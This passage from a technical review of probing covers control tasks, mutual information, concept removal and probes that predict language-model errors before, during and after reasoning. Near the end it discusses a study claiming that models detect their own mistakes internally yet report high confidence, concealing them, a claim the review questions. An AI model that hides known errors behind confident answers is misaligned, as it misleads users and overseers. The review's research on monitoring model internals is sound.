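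At layer 0, the control labels gave higher accuracy than the real labels but had a much longer description length. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs, and at this layer the control labels had higher accuracy in eight of them and a longer description length in all ten. They call accuracy wrong in these cases, which seems too harsh, because layer 0 contains no context. It therefore determines a word's control tag completely, but can't determine whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Description length also reflects the fact that the arbitrary tags take far more examples to learn. It was more stable too, since the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy depended on the random seed, but their ranking by description length did not.

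### The objection that nothing is added

Both methods assume that it makes sense to ask how much a hidden state contains about a concept. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that in one precise sense the answer is trivial. They start from mutual information, the amount by which knowing a representation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

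I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before you know R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once you do. A model computes R from the input sentence S, and computation cannot create information about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same representation, you could in principle recover S from R, so the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues think it is safe to assume that BERT, a language model released in 2018, gives each sentence a different representation, though they ignore the limited precision of stored numbers.

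BERT's representations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, as would those of an untrained network that kept every sentence distinct. A perfect probe would measure how well the text determines the label, which is a property of language rather than of the model.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the preference for simple probes. You can estimate the mutual information by subtracting a probe's average prediction loss on new data, in bits, from H(T). This estimate is too low on average, and a better probe brings it closer to the true value. On this view, you should always use the best probe you can train, and decoding a concept from the representation is no different from "just learning the task". They think selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, even though memory is part of knowing a language.

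The usual reply is that ease of extraction is what matters. It explains why Alain and Bengio's probes classified images far better from late layers than from raw pixels. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is reasonable to study, and their experiments show why it is needed. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT contains at least as much information about a word's tag as fastText does. But their estimate of this information was lower for BERT in six of the 11 languages they tested. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning to map representations to tags from limited data.

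Description length is one way to measure how easily a concept can be extracted from a representation, since two representations can have the same mutual information with the concept but need codes of very different lengths. The accuracy of a penalised linear probe is a cruder measure. When a study reports that a model "encodes" a concept, it can usually support only the claim that a certain kind of probe could decode the concept from a certain number of examples.

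The objection also leads to a useful baseline. To measure what context contributes, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText instead of using arbitrary labels. In every language, BERT provided more information about grammatical relations between words, where context should matter most. The gain was never more than about 12% of the total uncertainty. The raw scores alone would have made BERT's contribution look much larger.

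### What shuffled labels and untrained networks rule out

If a probe still clearly beats chance after you shuffle the labels across all the examples, there is a mistake in the fitting procedure, such as choosing the layer by its test score. This check can't rule out that the probe memorised word identities, which is why Hewitt and Liang kept each word's control tag fixed.

Probing an untrained network, as Alain and Bengio did with handwritten digits, shows how much of a probe's success does not depend on the network's training. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's trained word vectors through an untrained network in place of ELMo's own contextual layers. A linear probe on the result tagged the part of speech of 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's second layer. These similar accuracies don't show that the second layer learned nothing about parts of speech, because selectivity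 was only 20.6 for the untrained network, against 31.4 for the second layer. The probe on the untrained network therefore probably relied more on word identity.

Voita and Titov made a similar comparison by replacing the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random ones. On a larger tagging dataset, the first layer's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online description length rose from 192 to 294 kbits. But on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the trained second layer needed slightly more bits than the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kbits) under a second coding method, which counts the probe's complexity directly. Both baselines kept the trained word vectors, so the comparisons measure only what the contextual layers learned.

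### Accurate probes that find something else

A probe can pass all of these checks and still detect something that merely accompanies the concept. An image model may well have learned to represent grass and fences, and a probe for "horse" could use them. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well such a probe could perform. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained an ordinary linear probe on ResNet-50's representations of 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran the horse probe, for example, on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses.

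The second probe was trained without any pictures of horses. Even so, probes of this kind averaged 74% accuracy across the 148 objects, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes, on balanced test sets where guessing gives 50%. The weight vectors of the two kinds of probe for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

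Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. Their result does show that a probe can be highly accurate even when its direction does not represent the concept. Their estimate of how much of the accuracy is spurious is less convincing, because they used the first probe to choose the second one's training images, which made some similarity between the two inevitable. A cow mistaken for a horse also shares legs, fur and body shape with horses, and it isn't obvious that these features are spurious. The experiment was also a hard case for probes, with only 100 training images, no penalty on the weights, and training data that were perfectly separable for all 148 objects.

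A concept probe should be tested on images where the concept appears without its usual surroundings, or the surroundings without the concept, such as horses indoors and empty fields. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also used outlines of the objects to check whether a probe's score came from the object or its surroundings. They found that probes designed to account for where things are in the image generally matched the concept better.

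Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, deal with correlated concepts by reversing the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that takes a list of concepts as its input and predicts the hidden state. They score it by the share of the variation in hidden states that it fails to explain:

unexplained variance = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R²

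They then leave out one concept at a time, refit, and record how much the share of unexplained variance rises. In a hypothetical example, a regression on word identity and part of speech leaves 60% of the variance unexplained. If leaving out part of speech raises this to 61% and leaving out word identity raises it to 70%, word identity explains far more variance that the other concept cannot. An ordinary probe might still decode part of speech almost perfectly, because most words have only one.

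The encoding probe also puts different concepts on the same scale. In the speech model wav2vec2, Shen and colleagues' ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. This doesn't mean the speaker matters more to the representation, because the two tasks differ in their labels and difficulty. With the encoding probe, they found that the speaker's contribution varied strongly with what the model had been trained to do, and that grammar and vocabulary each explained something the other did not.

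If two concepts are nearly interchangeable, leaving out either one will make little difference even when the pair matters a great deal, so Shen and colleagues recommend also leaving out both together. The result also depends on which concepts are on the list. A concept that accounts for little of the variance could still have a large effect on the model's answer. Shen and colleagues note that their method is observational and cannot establish what role a concept plays in the model's computation.

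### Removing a concept

Testing whether a model uses a concept takes an intervention, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from the hidden states of BERT, which predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property and subtracted from each hidden state the part that lies along the probe's weights. For a probe with a single weight vector w, this is

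h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Afterwards, w·h′ = 0 for every example, so the original probe can no longer distinguish them. A new probe often can, by using other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained another probe on the altered hidden states, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a linear probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the final hidden states to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

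In their main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
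| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which suggests that BERT uses it. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode (always guessing the most common label would give only about 59% accuracy), but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

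In the top row, the procedure removed 738 directions from BERT's hidden states, which have only 768 coordinates. Removing that many destroys nearly everything, whatever the directions represent. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving the model the correct grammatical relation as an extra input and retraining the prediction step. Accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had removed more than the grammatical relation. In a second experiment, BERT had to predict hidden words. The steps needed to remove grammatical relations added up to 820 directions, more than the hidden state has coordinates, and accuracy fell to 4.67%, the same as after removing random directions.

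The second experiment also weakens the finding about phrase boundaries. When the word was hidden, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Phrase boundaries may therefore help BERT a little when it has to guess a word, even if they don't help when it can see the word. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may process them at an earlier layer, so a removal that doesn't lower accuracy is evidence only about the layer and task tested.

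Removing the directions a probe relies on can also leave the same information encoded in another form. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, used artificial images in 18 classes, each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of edge. Linear probes could decode all three from several image models. When Lovering and Pavlick removed the most informative directions for layout, for example, the layout probe fell to around chance, while the shape and edge probes mostly still worked. But a classifier for the 18 classes still chose classes with the right layout far more often than chance. Removing more directions damaged its performance on all three concepts.

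Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the models may represent each combination of concepts separately, in addition to the individual concepts, and that the classifier relies on the combinations. They say they can't tell whether the problem lies in the models' representations or in their own removal method, which removes only linear information.

### Code concepts that probes find and ablation often misses

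In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) applied both kinds of test to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open-weight coding model. For each concept in Python's grammar, such as an import statement or a while loop, Wilam generated prompts that use it and others that contain its keyword in a string, a comment or a variable name. Linear probes for 24 concepts distinguished the two kinds of prompt with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy at all 28 of the model's layers.

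The keyword alone can't explain these scores, because it appears in both kinds of prompt, but the surrounding text might. Quotation marks, comment signs and the rest of a variable name show that a keyword doesn't have its usual function, and a probe could detect them even if the activations didn't represent loops or imports. The near-perfect accuracy in the earliest layers, where the model has done little processing, fits this explanation. Wilam also found that every neuron above the activity threshold was active in all variations of a prompt, and interprets this as a sign of stable concept detectors. It could also mean that the prompts in each set were very similar at the final token, where Wilam recorded the activations.

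A text classifier trained on the same prompts would show how much the text around the keywords helps distinguish the two sets. Another good test would train the probes on prompts with misplaced keywords in strings and test them on prompts with misplaced keywords in comments. Wilam reports neither test, so the scores show that the model's hidden states distinguish the two sets of prompts, but not that the difference is grammatical.

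For the ablation test, Wilam selected neurons that were consistently active when the construct was in use but not when its keyword was misplaced, and set them to zero at one layer. The table shows how this changed the log-probability of the expected token for real uses relative to misplaced keywords. A negative number means that the ablation lowered the log-probability more for real uses.

| Concept | Neurons removed | Effect | Effect of removing random neurons |
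|---|---|---|---|
| Import | 72 | −0.054 | −0.007 |
| Try | 473 | −0.053 | +0.066 |
| While | 299 | −0.051 | +0.042 |
| Assert | 176 | −0.032 | +0.004 |
| Function definition | 86 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| For | 44 | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| Break | 362 | −0.032 | −0.066 |

Wilam counts the first four as clear effects and the next two as marginal. Break failed because removing random neurons had twice the effect. Concepts with fewer than about 20 such neurons showed no measurable effect, even though their probes were more than 97% accurate. The clear effects are also small. If the logarithms are natural, −0.054 means the expected token's probability fell by about 5% relative to the prompts with misplaced keywords. Wilam gives no margin of error.

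Wilam attributes the missing effects to the ablation removing only neurons above a fixed threshold of activity, while a probe can combine weak signals from many neurons. That is plausible, but the model may instead not use what the probe detects, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Removing the probes' own directions, as Elazar and colleagues did, would have tested more directly whether the model uses the information that the probes decode.

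## Predicting an error before the model answers

An error probe can make its prediction before the model writes anything, as Di Cicco's did for programming tasks. Much of the other work uses factual questions, because the answers are only a few words long and a program can check them against a list. A probe on the last token of the question needs only a single pass through the model, so it takes far less compute than sampling ten answers and comparing them.

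### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They added an extra output to each model and read it at the last token of the question. To make the labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. If 20 of the 30 were right, the question appeared 20 times in the training data as "known" and 10 times as "not known".

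Kadavath and colleagues also retrained the rest of the model, so this was not a linear probe. Their results show that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that the information was linearly decodable before the retraining.

The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. With no further training, its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on the school maths problems of GSM8K and 0.606 on filling in the last word of a passage. Adding the other tasks, but not GSM8K, to the training data raised the GSM8K score to 0.752.

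The estimates also depended on the context. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues preceded the question with a Wikipedia article containing the answer.

### A single direction for correctness

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried a much simpler predictor on six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw three worked examples followed by a question, and always chose the most probable next token, so it had only one answer per question. They recorded the hidden state h at the last token of the question and took the difference of means:

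w = mean(h when the answer was correct) − mean(h when it was wrong)

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the point halfway between the two means. For example, if the means were (3, 1) and (1, 1), then w = (2, 0) and μ = (2, 1), and a new hidden state (2.5, 4) would score 0.5. High scores predict correct answers. Reversing the sign gives an error score with the same AUROC.

To choose a layer, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions and ran three-fold cross-validation on every second layer of the small models and every fourth layer of the large ones. Early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle layers. The best layer was 14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, and 76 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained the direction on other TriviaQA questions and tested it unchanged on five more datasets: the birth years of notable people, the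 countries that cities belong to, the winners of Olympic gold medals, simple arithmetic, and GSM8K.

They compared the probe with two baselines. For the first, they asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The second was a logistic regression trained on the same correctness labels, but with an OpenAI embedding of the question (a vector of 3,072 numbers representing the text) in place of the hidden state. Each table cell gives the probe's AUROC, then the embedding classifier's.

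| Model | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 / 0.852 | 0.722 / 0.630 | 0.732 / 0.663 | 0.858 / 0.528 | 0.680 / 0.623 | 0.534 / 0.558 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 / 0.759 | 0.708 / 0.583 | 0.880 / 0.672 | 0.835 / 0.449 | 0.770 / 0.568 | 0.499 / 0.573 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 / 0.807 | 0.800 / 0.723 | 0.842 / 0.708 | 0.837 / 0.400 | 0.586 / 0.622 | 0.601 / 0.584 |
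| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.735 / 0.790 | 0.825 / 0.709 | 0.879 / 0.663 | 0.847 / 0.337 | 0.638 / 0.601 | 0.552 / 0.576 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 / 0.846 | 0.760 / 0.673 | 0.880 / 0.710 | 0.782 / 0.493 | 0.645 / 0.638 | 0.579 / 0.559 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 / 0.789 | 0.680 / 0.623 | 0.840 / 0.682 | 0.844 / 0.454 | 0.670 / 0.626 | 0.578 / 0.598 |

On TriviaQA itself, the embedding classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, usually by about 0.05 AUROC. A more flexible classifier that used boosted decision trees on the same embeddings beat the probe for all six, by 0.03 to 0.11. So for questions like the training questions, you could predict errors better without access to the model's hidden states.

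On new factual datasets, the probe usually outperformed both baselines. It beat the better one by 6 to 12 points on people and by 7 to 22 on cities. The lead was small on medals, and for Qwen the embedding classifier did better. Stated confidence was usually a weak baseline, but for the 70-billion-parameter Llama it reached 0.913 on arithmetic, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states hold a signal about the model's competence that the text of the question lacks. But their comparison changed the fitting method as well as the input. A logistic regression can fit the peculiarities of TriviaQA more closely than a difference of means can, which may have hurt its transfer. The boosted trees, which are even more flexible, did worse than logistic regression on people and cities for every model. A difference of means on the embeddings would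 have been a fairer comparison.

None of the methods worked on GSM8K, where the best score was 0.601. This is a failure of transfer rather than proof that the hidden states contain nothing useful, because directions trained on GSM8K itself had an accuracy of 65% to 67% there, compared with 50% for those trained on TriviaQA. (These accuracies presumably give equal weight to right and wrong answers. Otherwise, always predicting failure would score higher for three of the six models, which fail at least 85% of GSM8K questions.)

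A probe can have a good AUROC on a new dataset even if its old threshold no longer works. Qwen's TriviaQA direction ranked the city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.842, but its accuracy with the TriviaQA threshold was only 51.5%. A direction and threshold trained on city questions gave 76.2%. Using such a probe for yes-or-no decisions on a new kind of question will therefore require some labelled examples of that kind.

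### How many examples the probe needs

Training the direction may take relatively few labelled examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues retrained it on TriviaQA samples of different sizes, ten times for each size. It was useful with 160 questions, and with 2,560 it matched the direction trained on all 48,540. Larger models needed fewer examples. Training on more trivia questions made no difference to its performance on GSM8K.

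They see this efficiency as evidence that the models represent correctness linearly, but it could also mean that the probe detects some other simple property of the questions, such as how famous their subjects are. Most of the directions they learned from the smaller datasets were nearly perpendicular to one another, which suggests that some of them reflect cues specific to their dataset. The directions for people and cities were exceptions, and both were also closer to the TriviaQA direction.

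### Questions the model declines to answer

Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. The questions that got this reply had lower scores on average than the ones the models answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction also measures confidence, and that a model declines to answer only when its confidence is very low.

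They had labelled "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they trained the direction, so it isn't surprising that these replies fell on the error side. It is more informative that the replies lie further out than ordinary errors. But the labelling also means that part of the AUROC may come from detecting questions the model would decline anyway, where nobody needs a warning. Recomputing the AUROC without those questions would show how well the probe predicts the confident errors that people want to catch.

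The highest-scoring correct answers in the birth-year dataset were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the lowest-scoring wrong answers was "I don't know", given for a member of a German royal family listed only as "Victoria". Nearly any language model would do better on Einstein than on Victoria, so a probe could produce this ranking even if it captured nothing specific to the model it was trained on.

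### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

Researchers disagree about how much of a probe's success comes from this kind of general difficulty. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that it is a large part. They list several properties of a question that predict errors by themselves:

- Its domain. A model may be good at science and weak at history, so the topic alone predicts many of its errors.
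- Its format. A guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, while a guess at an open question is almost never right.
- Gaps in the answer key. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" gets marked wrong, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have incomplete keys.

In the first case, the probe learns from the labels that this model is weak at history. The hidden state only has to encode that the question is about history, which another model's hidden state would encode equally well.

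Seo and colleagues propose measuring self-awareness as the full predictor's score minus the score that question-side information could achieve alone. By this measure, existing methods rely heavily on question-side information. But the measure can be too strict. If a model lacks knowledge mainly about obscure people, its internal signal of not knowing will overlap with the obscurity of the question, and the subtraction attributes all of that overlap to the question.

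Comparing two answers to the same question holds the question's difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* did this with hidden states from early in the reasoning. This can't be done before the model starts writing, because both answers then share one hidden state. That leaves comparisons between models. If a probe detects what one model knows, it should predict that model's errors better than a probe on another model's hidden states, even when both probes are trained on the first model's labels.

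Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2022. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly.

| Trivia questions | Mean estimate by A | Mean estimate by B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

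Models A and B each gave higher estimates of success for the questions they could answer, but only by about 6 percentage points. Each model was also trained to predict the other's success. On B's answers, the predictor trained from B had an AUROC of 0.872 and the one trained from A had 0.846. On A's answers, both had 0.863. So the signal was partly specific to the model but mostly shared.

### Predicting one model's errors from another's hidden states

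In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough version of this test with linear probes. They used three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and later one with 32 billion, on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. For each model, they trained probes to predict its errors from its own hidden states and from those of the other models, taken at the last token of the question. They chose the regularisation penalty by nested cross-validation and averaged the AUROC over layers.

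On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding one, because any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. If two models each answer half the questions correctly and agree in this way on 80% of them, knowing only which questions the second model got right is enough to predict the first model's errors with an AUROC of 0.80, which is about what many published error probes score.

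They therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another language model, first for all questions and then for the disagreements.

| Model whose errors the probes predict | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 / +0.023 | +0.018 / +0.034 | +0.021 / +0.025 |
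| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 / +0.032 | 0.000 / +0.018 | −0.012 / +0.020 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.005 / +0.016 | −0.010 / +0.015 | −0.007 / +0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 / 0.000 | −0.010 / +0.022 | −0.006 / +0.015 |

On disagreements, the model's own hidden states had the advantage in 11 of the 12 cases, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The advantage was close to zero in early layers and began to grow around layers 10 to 15, which would make sense if the signal comes from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact from memory. On maths problems, there was no consistent advantage at any layer.

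Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual advantage as about 5% of the distance from the best other probe's score to a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 was 6.8% of that distance. This implies the best other probe scored about 0.50 on the disagreements and Gemma's own about 0.53, compared with roughly 0.75 for its own probe on all questions. The same calculation for the other cases also puts the model's own probe between about 0.5 and 0.6. A probe this weak is of little practical use on the disagreements, where self-knowledge would matter most.

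The test may also exaggerate the gap. When two models disagree, one is right and the other is wrong, so any signal in the second model's hidden states about its own success would push its probe toward wrong predictions about the first model. Such a signal would still be specific to a model, so the gap is evidence of some self-knowledge. But part of the gap may come from those wrong predictions rather than from accurate predictions by the first model's probe.

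In another experiment, Ashuach and colleagues gave the model only the names and nouns from each question, in the form "This text discusses …", and trained a new probe to predict whether it had answered the original question correctly. The new probe had 75% of the full-question probe's advantage over chance on TriviaQA and 54% on Mintaka. Much of the signal therefore comes from which people and things a question mentions. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a name can be familiar to one model and not to another.

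Other comparisons have found even less self-knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a language model trained on the past successes and failures of many models. It predicted other models' correctness as well as its own, and did better than models trained only to predict themselves. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) used probes to predict a model's accuracy on whole task categories and under different image conditions, and looked for the part of that accuracy particular to the model. In predicting GLM-4.6V-Flash's accuracy across image conditions, a probe on its own hidden states reached a partial correlation of 0.44, while probes on two other models reached 0.35 and 0.33, a difference within the margin of error. For task categories, the paper found nothing particular to any model. Each probe had only about 23 categories or 70 image conditions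 to learn from, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Maths and code

The TriviaQA direction failed on GSM8K, but probes trained on maths can predict success on maths. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted penalised logistic regressions to hidden states from the end of the prompt. Averaged over three maths datasets, including GSM8K, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in the question and 0.61 for question length. On code, the word-based classifier did nearly as well as the probe for some models (0.86 against 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B) and slightly better for one.

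Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested probes on about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on secondary school students' results. The probes predicted these human ratings, which don't depend on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87. They predicted the model's own success rate less well, with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar figure of 0.88 for human ratings.

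The probes still predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did, and Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode their own difficulty, distinct from human difficulty. But problems that are hard for language models in general may also differ from those that are hard for students, so the comparison doesn't separate difficulty specific to one model from difficulty shared across models. The cross-model results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest that most of it is shared for maths.

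Errors became harder for a linear probe to predict as the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with adjustable reasoning effort, accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% at low effort to 92.0% at high effort, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so the representations may have held information that the linear probe couldn't use. Longer reasoning also means that more happens between the probe's prediction and the model's answer.

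### Where the signal arises in the network

Another approach to the dispute is to damage the model and see whether the probe's output changes along with the answer. If a probe only measured how hard a question looks, you could disrupt the model's recall of a fact without changing the probe's output. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCIURus* on eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They trained a logistic probe on the last layer to predict the share of 32 sampled answers that were correct.

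In their most precise experiment, they ran each question three times. The clean run was normal. In the corrupted run, they replaced the vectors for the subject's name with zeros. In the restored run, they kept that damage but put back the clean hidden state at one location in the network. They then checked whether restoring that location had the same proportional effect on the model's probability of the correct answer, m, as on the probe's output, p:

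(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

For example, if the probability of the right answer is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after restoring one location, the probe's output should also recover halfway. This rule explained more than 60% of the variation in m in most cases. It did better than a version with shuffled locations on 403 of the 414 combinations of model and question tested.

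Teplica and colleagues also switched off whole attention and MLP steps, one at a time. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, steps that mattered for accuracy tended to matter for the probe too, although the match was looser, with a median of 33% of the variation explained. They conclude that the probe's signal arises largely in the same parts of the network as the answer.

This makes it less likely that the probes depend on a separate estimate of difficulty, but they could still be measuring only how famous a person is. Erasing a person's name removes information about their fame as well as the route to facts about them, so a probe that measured only fame would also fail when the name was erased and recover when it was restored. The model also computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer, so a probe on that layer may be picking up something close to the model's confidence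 in its first word, which you can observe without a probe.

The experiment with restored hidden states also left out questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less, because the model then had almost no correct recall to disrupt and restore. The excluded questions include the model's confident errors, such as its answer about which instrument the musician Terence Blanchard plays. Teplica and colleagues suggest that in some such cases the probe may follow the path of the model's favoured answer, right or wrong.

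## Detecting and locating errors during and after reasoning

An error probe applied after the model has written some of its reasoning can use more information, because the hidden states then reflect the model's own words as well as the question. But anyone can read those words, so the probe also has to predict errors better than a reader or a text classifier would.

### Probes on finished maths solutions

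Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked nine open-weight models to solve maths problems step by step and end with a line giving the answer. They took the hidden state at the last token of each trace (the reasoning a model writes in one attempt) and used penalised logistic regression to predict from it whether the answer was wrong. They trained these probes on 100 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, chose the layer by cross-validation, and tested five of the nine probes on another 200 MATH-500 problems.

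| Model | Accuracy | Cross-validated AUROC | AUROC on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | – |

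Five of the nine models had a cross-validated AUROC above 0.9, which Yuan and colleagues emphasise, but these scores are somewhat too high because they come from the best layer. Two of the five were also scored on new problems, and the AUROC of one fell from 0.918 to 0.724. The headline AUROC of 0.95 therefore comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-3B.

The accuracy column is also strange, because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved about half as many problems as the 14-billion-parameter one, and larger models in a family usually do better at maths. This might be because Yuan and colleagues stopped the models after 512 tokens in some runs and 1,024 in others. A solution that hits the limit has no answer line, so it would presumably count as wrong, and its last token falls in the middle of a step. A probe could then get a high score just by telling finished solutions from unfinished ones,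 which you can do from the text alone.

That would fit with the least accurate model also having the highest AUROC, and with how little data the probe needed, since 10 training problems were enough for a cross-validated AUROC of 0.917 on Qwen2.5-3B. But Yuan and colleagues don't report how many solutions hit the limit, so this is only a suspicion. Refitting the probe without the unfinished solutions would show whether it is right.

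In a separate analysis of 89 problems, the probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B at the end of the full trace was 0.800. Yuan and colleagues don't explain why this is so much lower than the 0.953 they report for the same model. The probe outperforms agreement among five sampled answers, which reached 0.823, only if the higher figure is right.

### Whether models hide errors that they detect

Yuan and colleagues also applied the probe at the end of the first reasoning step, again with Qwen2.5-3B, and got an AUROC of 0.787 (95% confidence interval 0.634 to 0.840). They describe this as 98% of full-trace performance, dividing 0.787 by the full-trace score of 0.800. It makes more sense to subtract the chance score of 0.5 from both numbers before dividing. The first step then has 96% of the full trace's advantage over chance, or 63% if you use the higher of the two full-trace scores.

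They compared this with a logistic regression on the words of the first step, with each word weighted by how often it appeared there and how rare it was elsewhere. The regression's AUROC was only 0.590. Asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model gave its wrong answers an average of 4.55 and its right ones 4.87. They conclude that models internally detect their errors but conceal them.

The text classifier is too weak to show that the probe detects errors that aren't visible in the text. In one of the paper's examples, a farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the question is how much he collects in a week. The model calculates 260 litres a day, multiplies by 30 instead of 7, and answers 7,800 with a confidence of 5 out of 5. The probe gives it an error score of 0.932. Yuan and colleagues write that no surface cue distinguishes this trace from a correct one,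 but the mistake is written in the trace. A word-count classifier can't detect that a week doesn't have 30 days, while another language model reading the solution probably could. The gap of 0.197 between the two AUROCs measures what word counts miss, much of which may be visible in the text.

The comparison was also uneven, because the hidden state at the end of the first step reflects the question as well as the step, while the text classifier saw only the step. Lugoloobi and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 0.84 on maths with another Qwen model before the model had written anything, so the 0.787 after one step could come entirely from how hard the problem looks. Many traces would not yet contain a mistake to detect.

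To check for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong traces on the same problem. They report the difference between the average scores as Cohen's d, which divides it by the spread of the scores. If both groups of scores are roughly normal with the same spread, you can convert this to an AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

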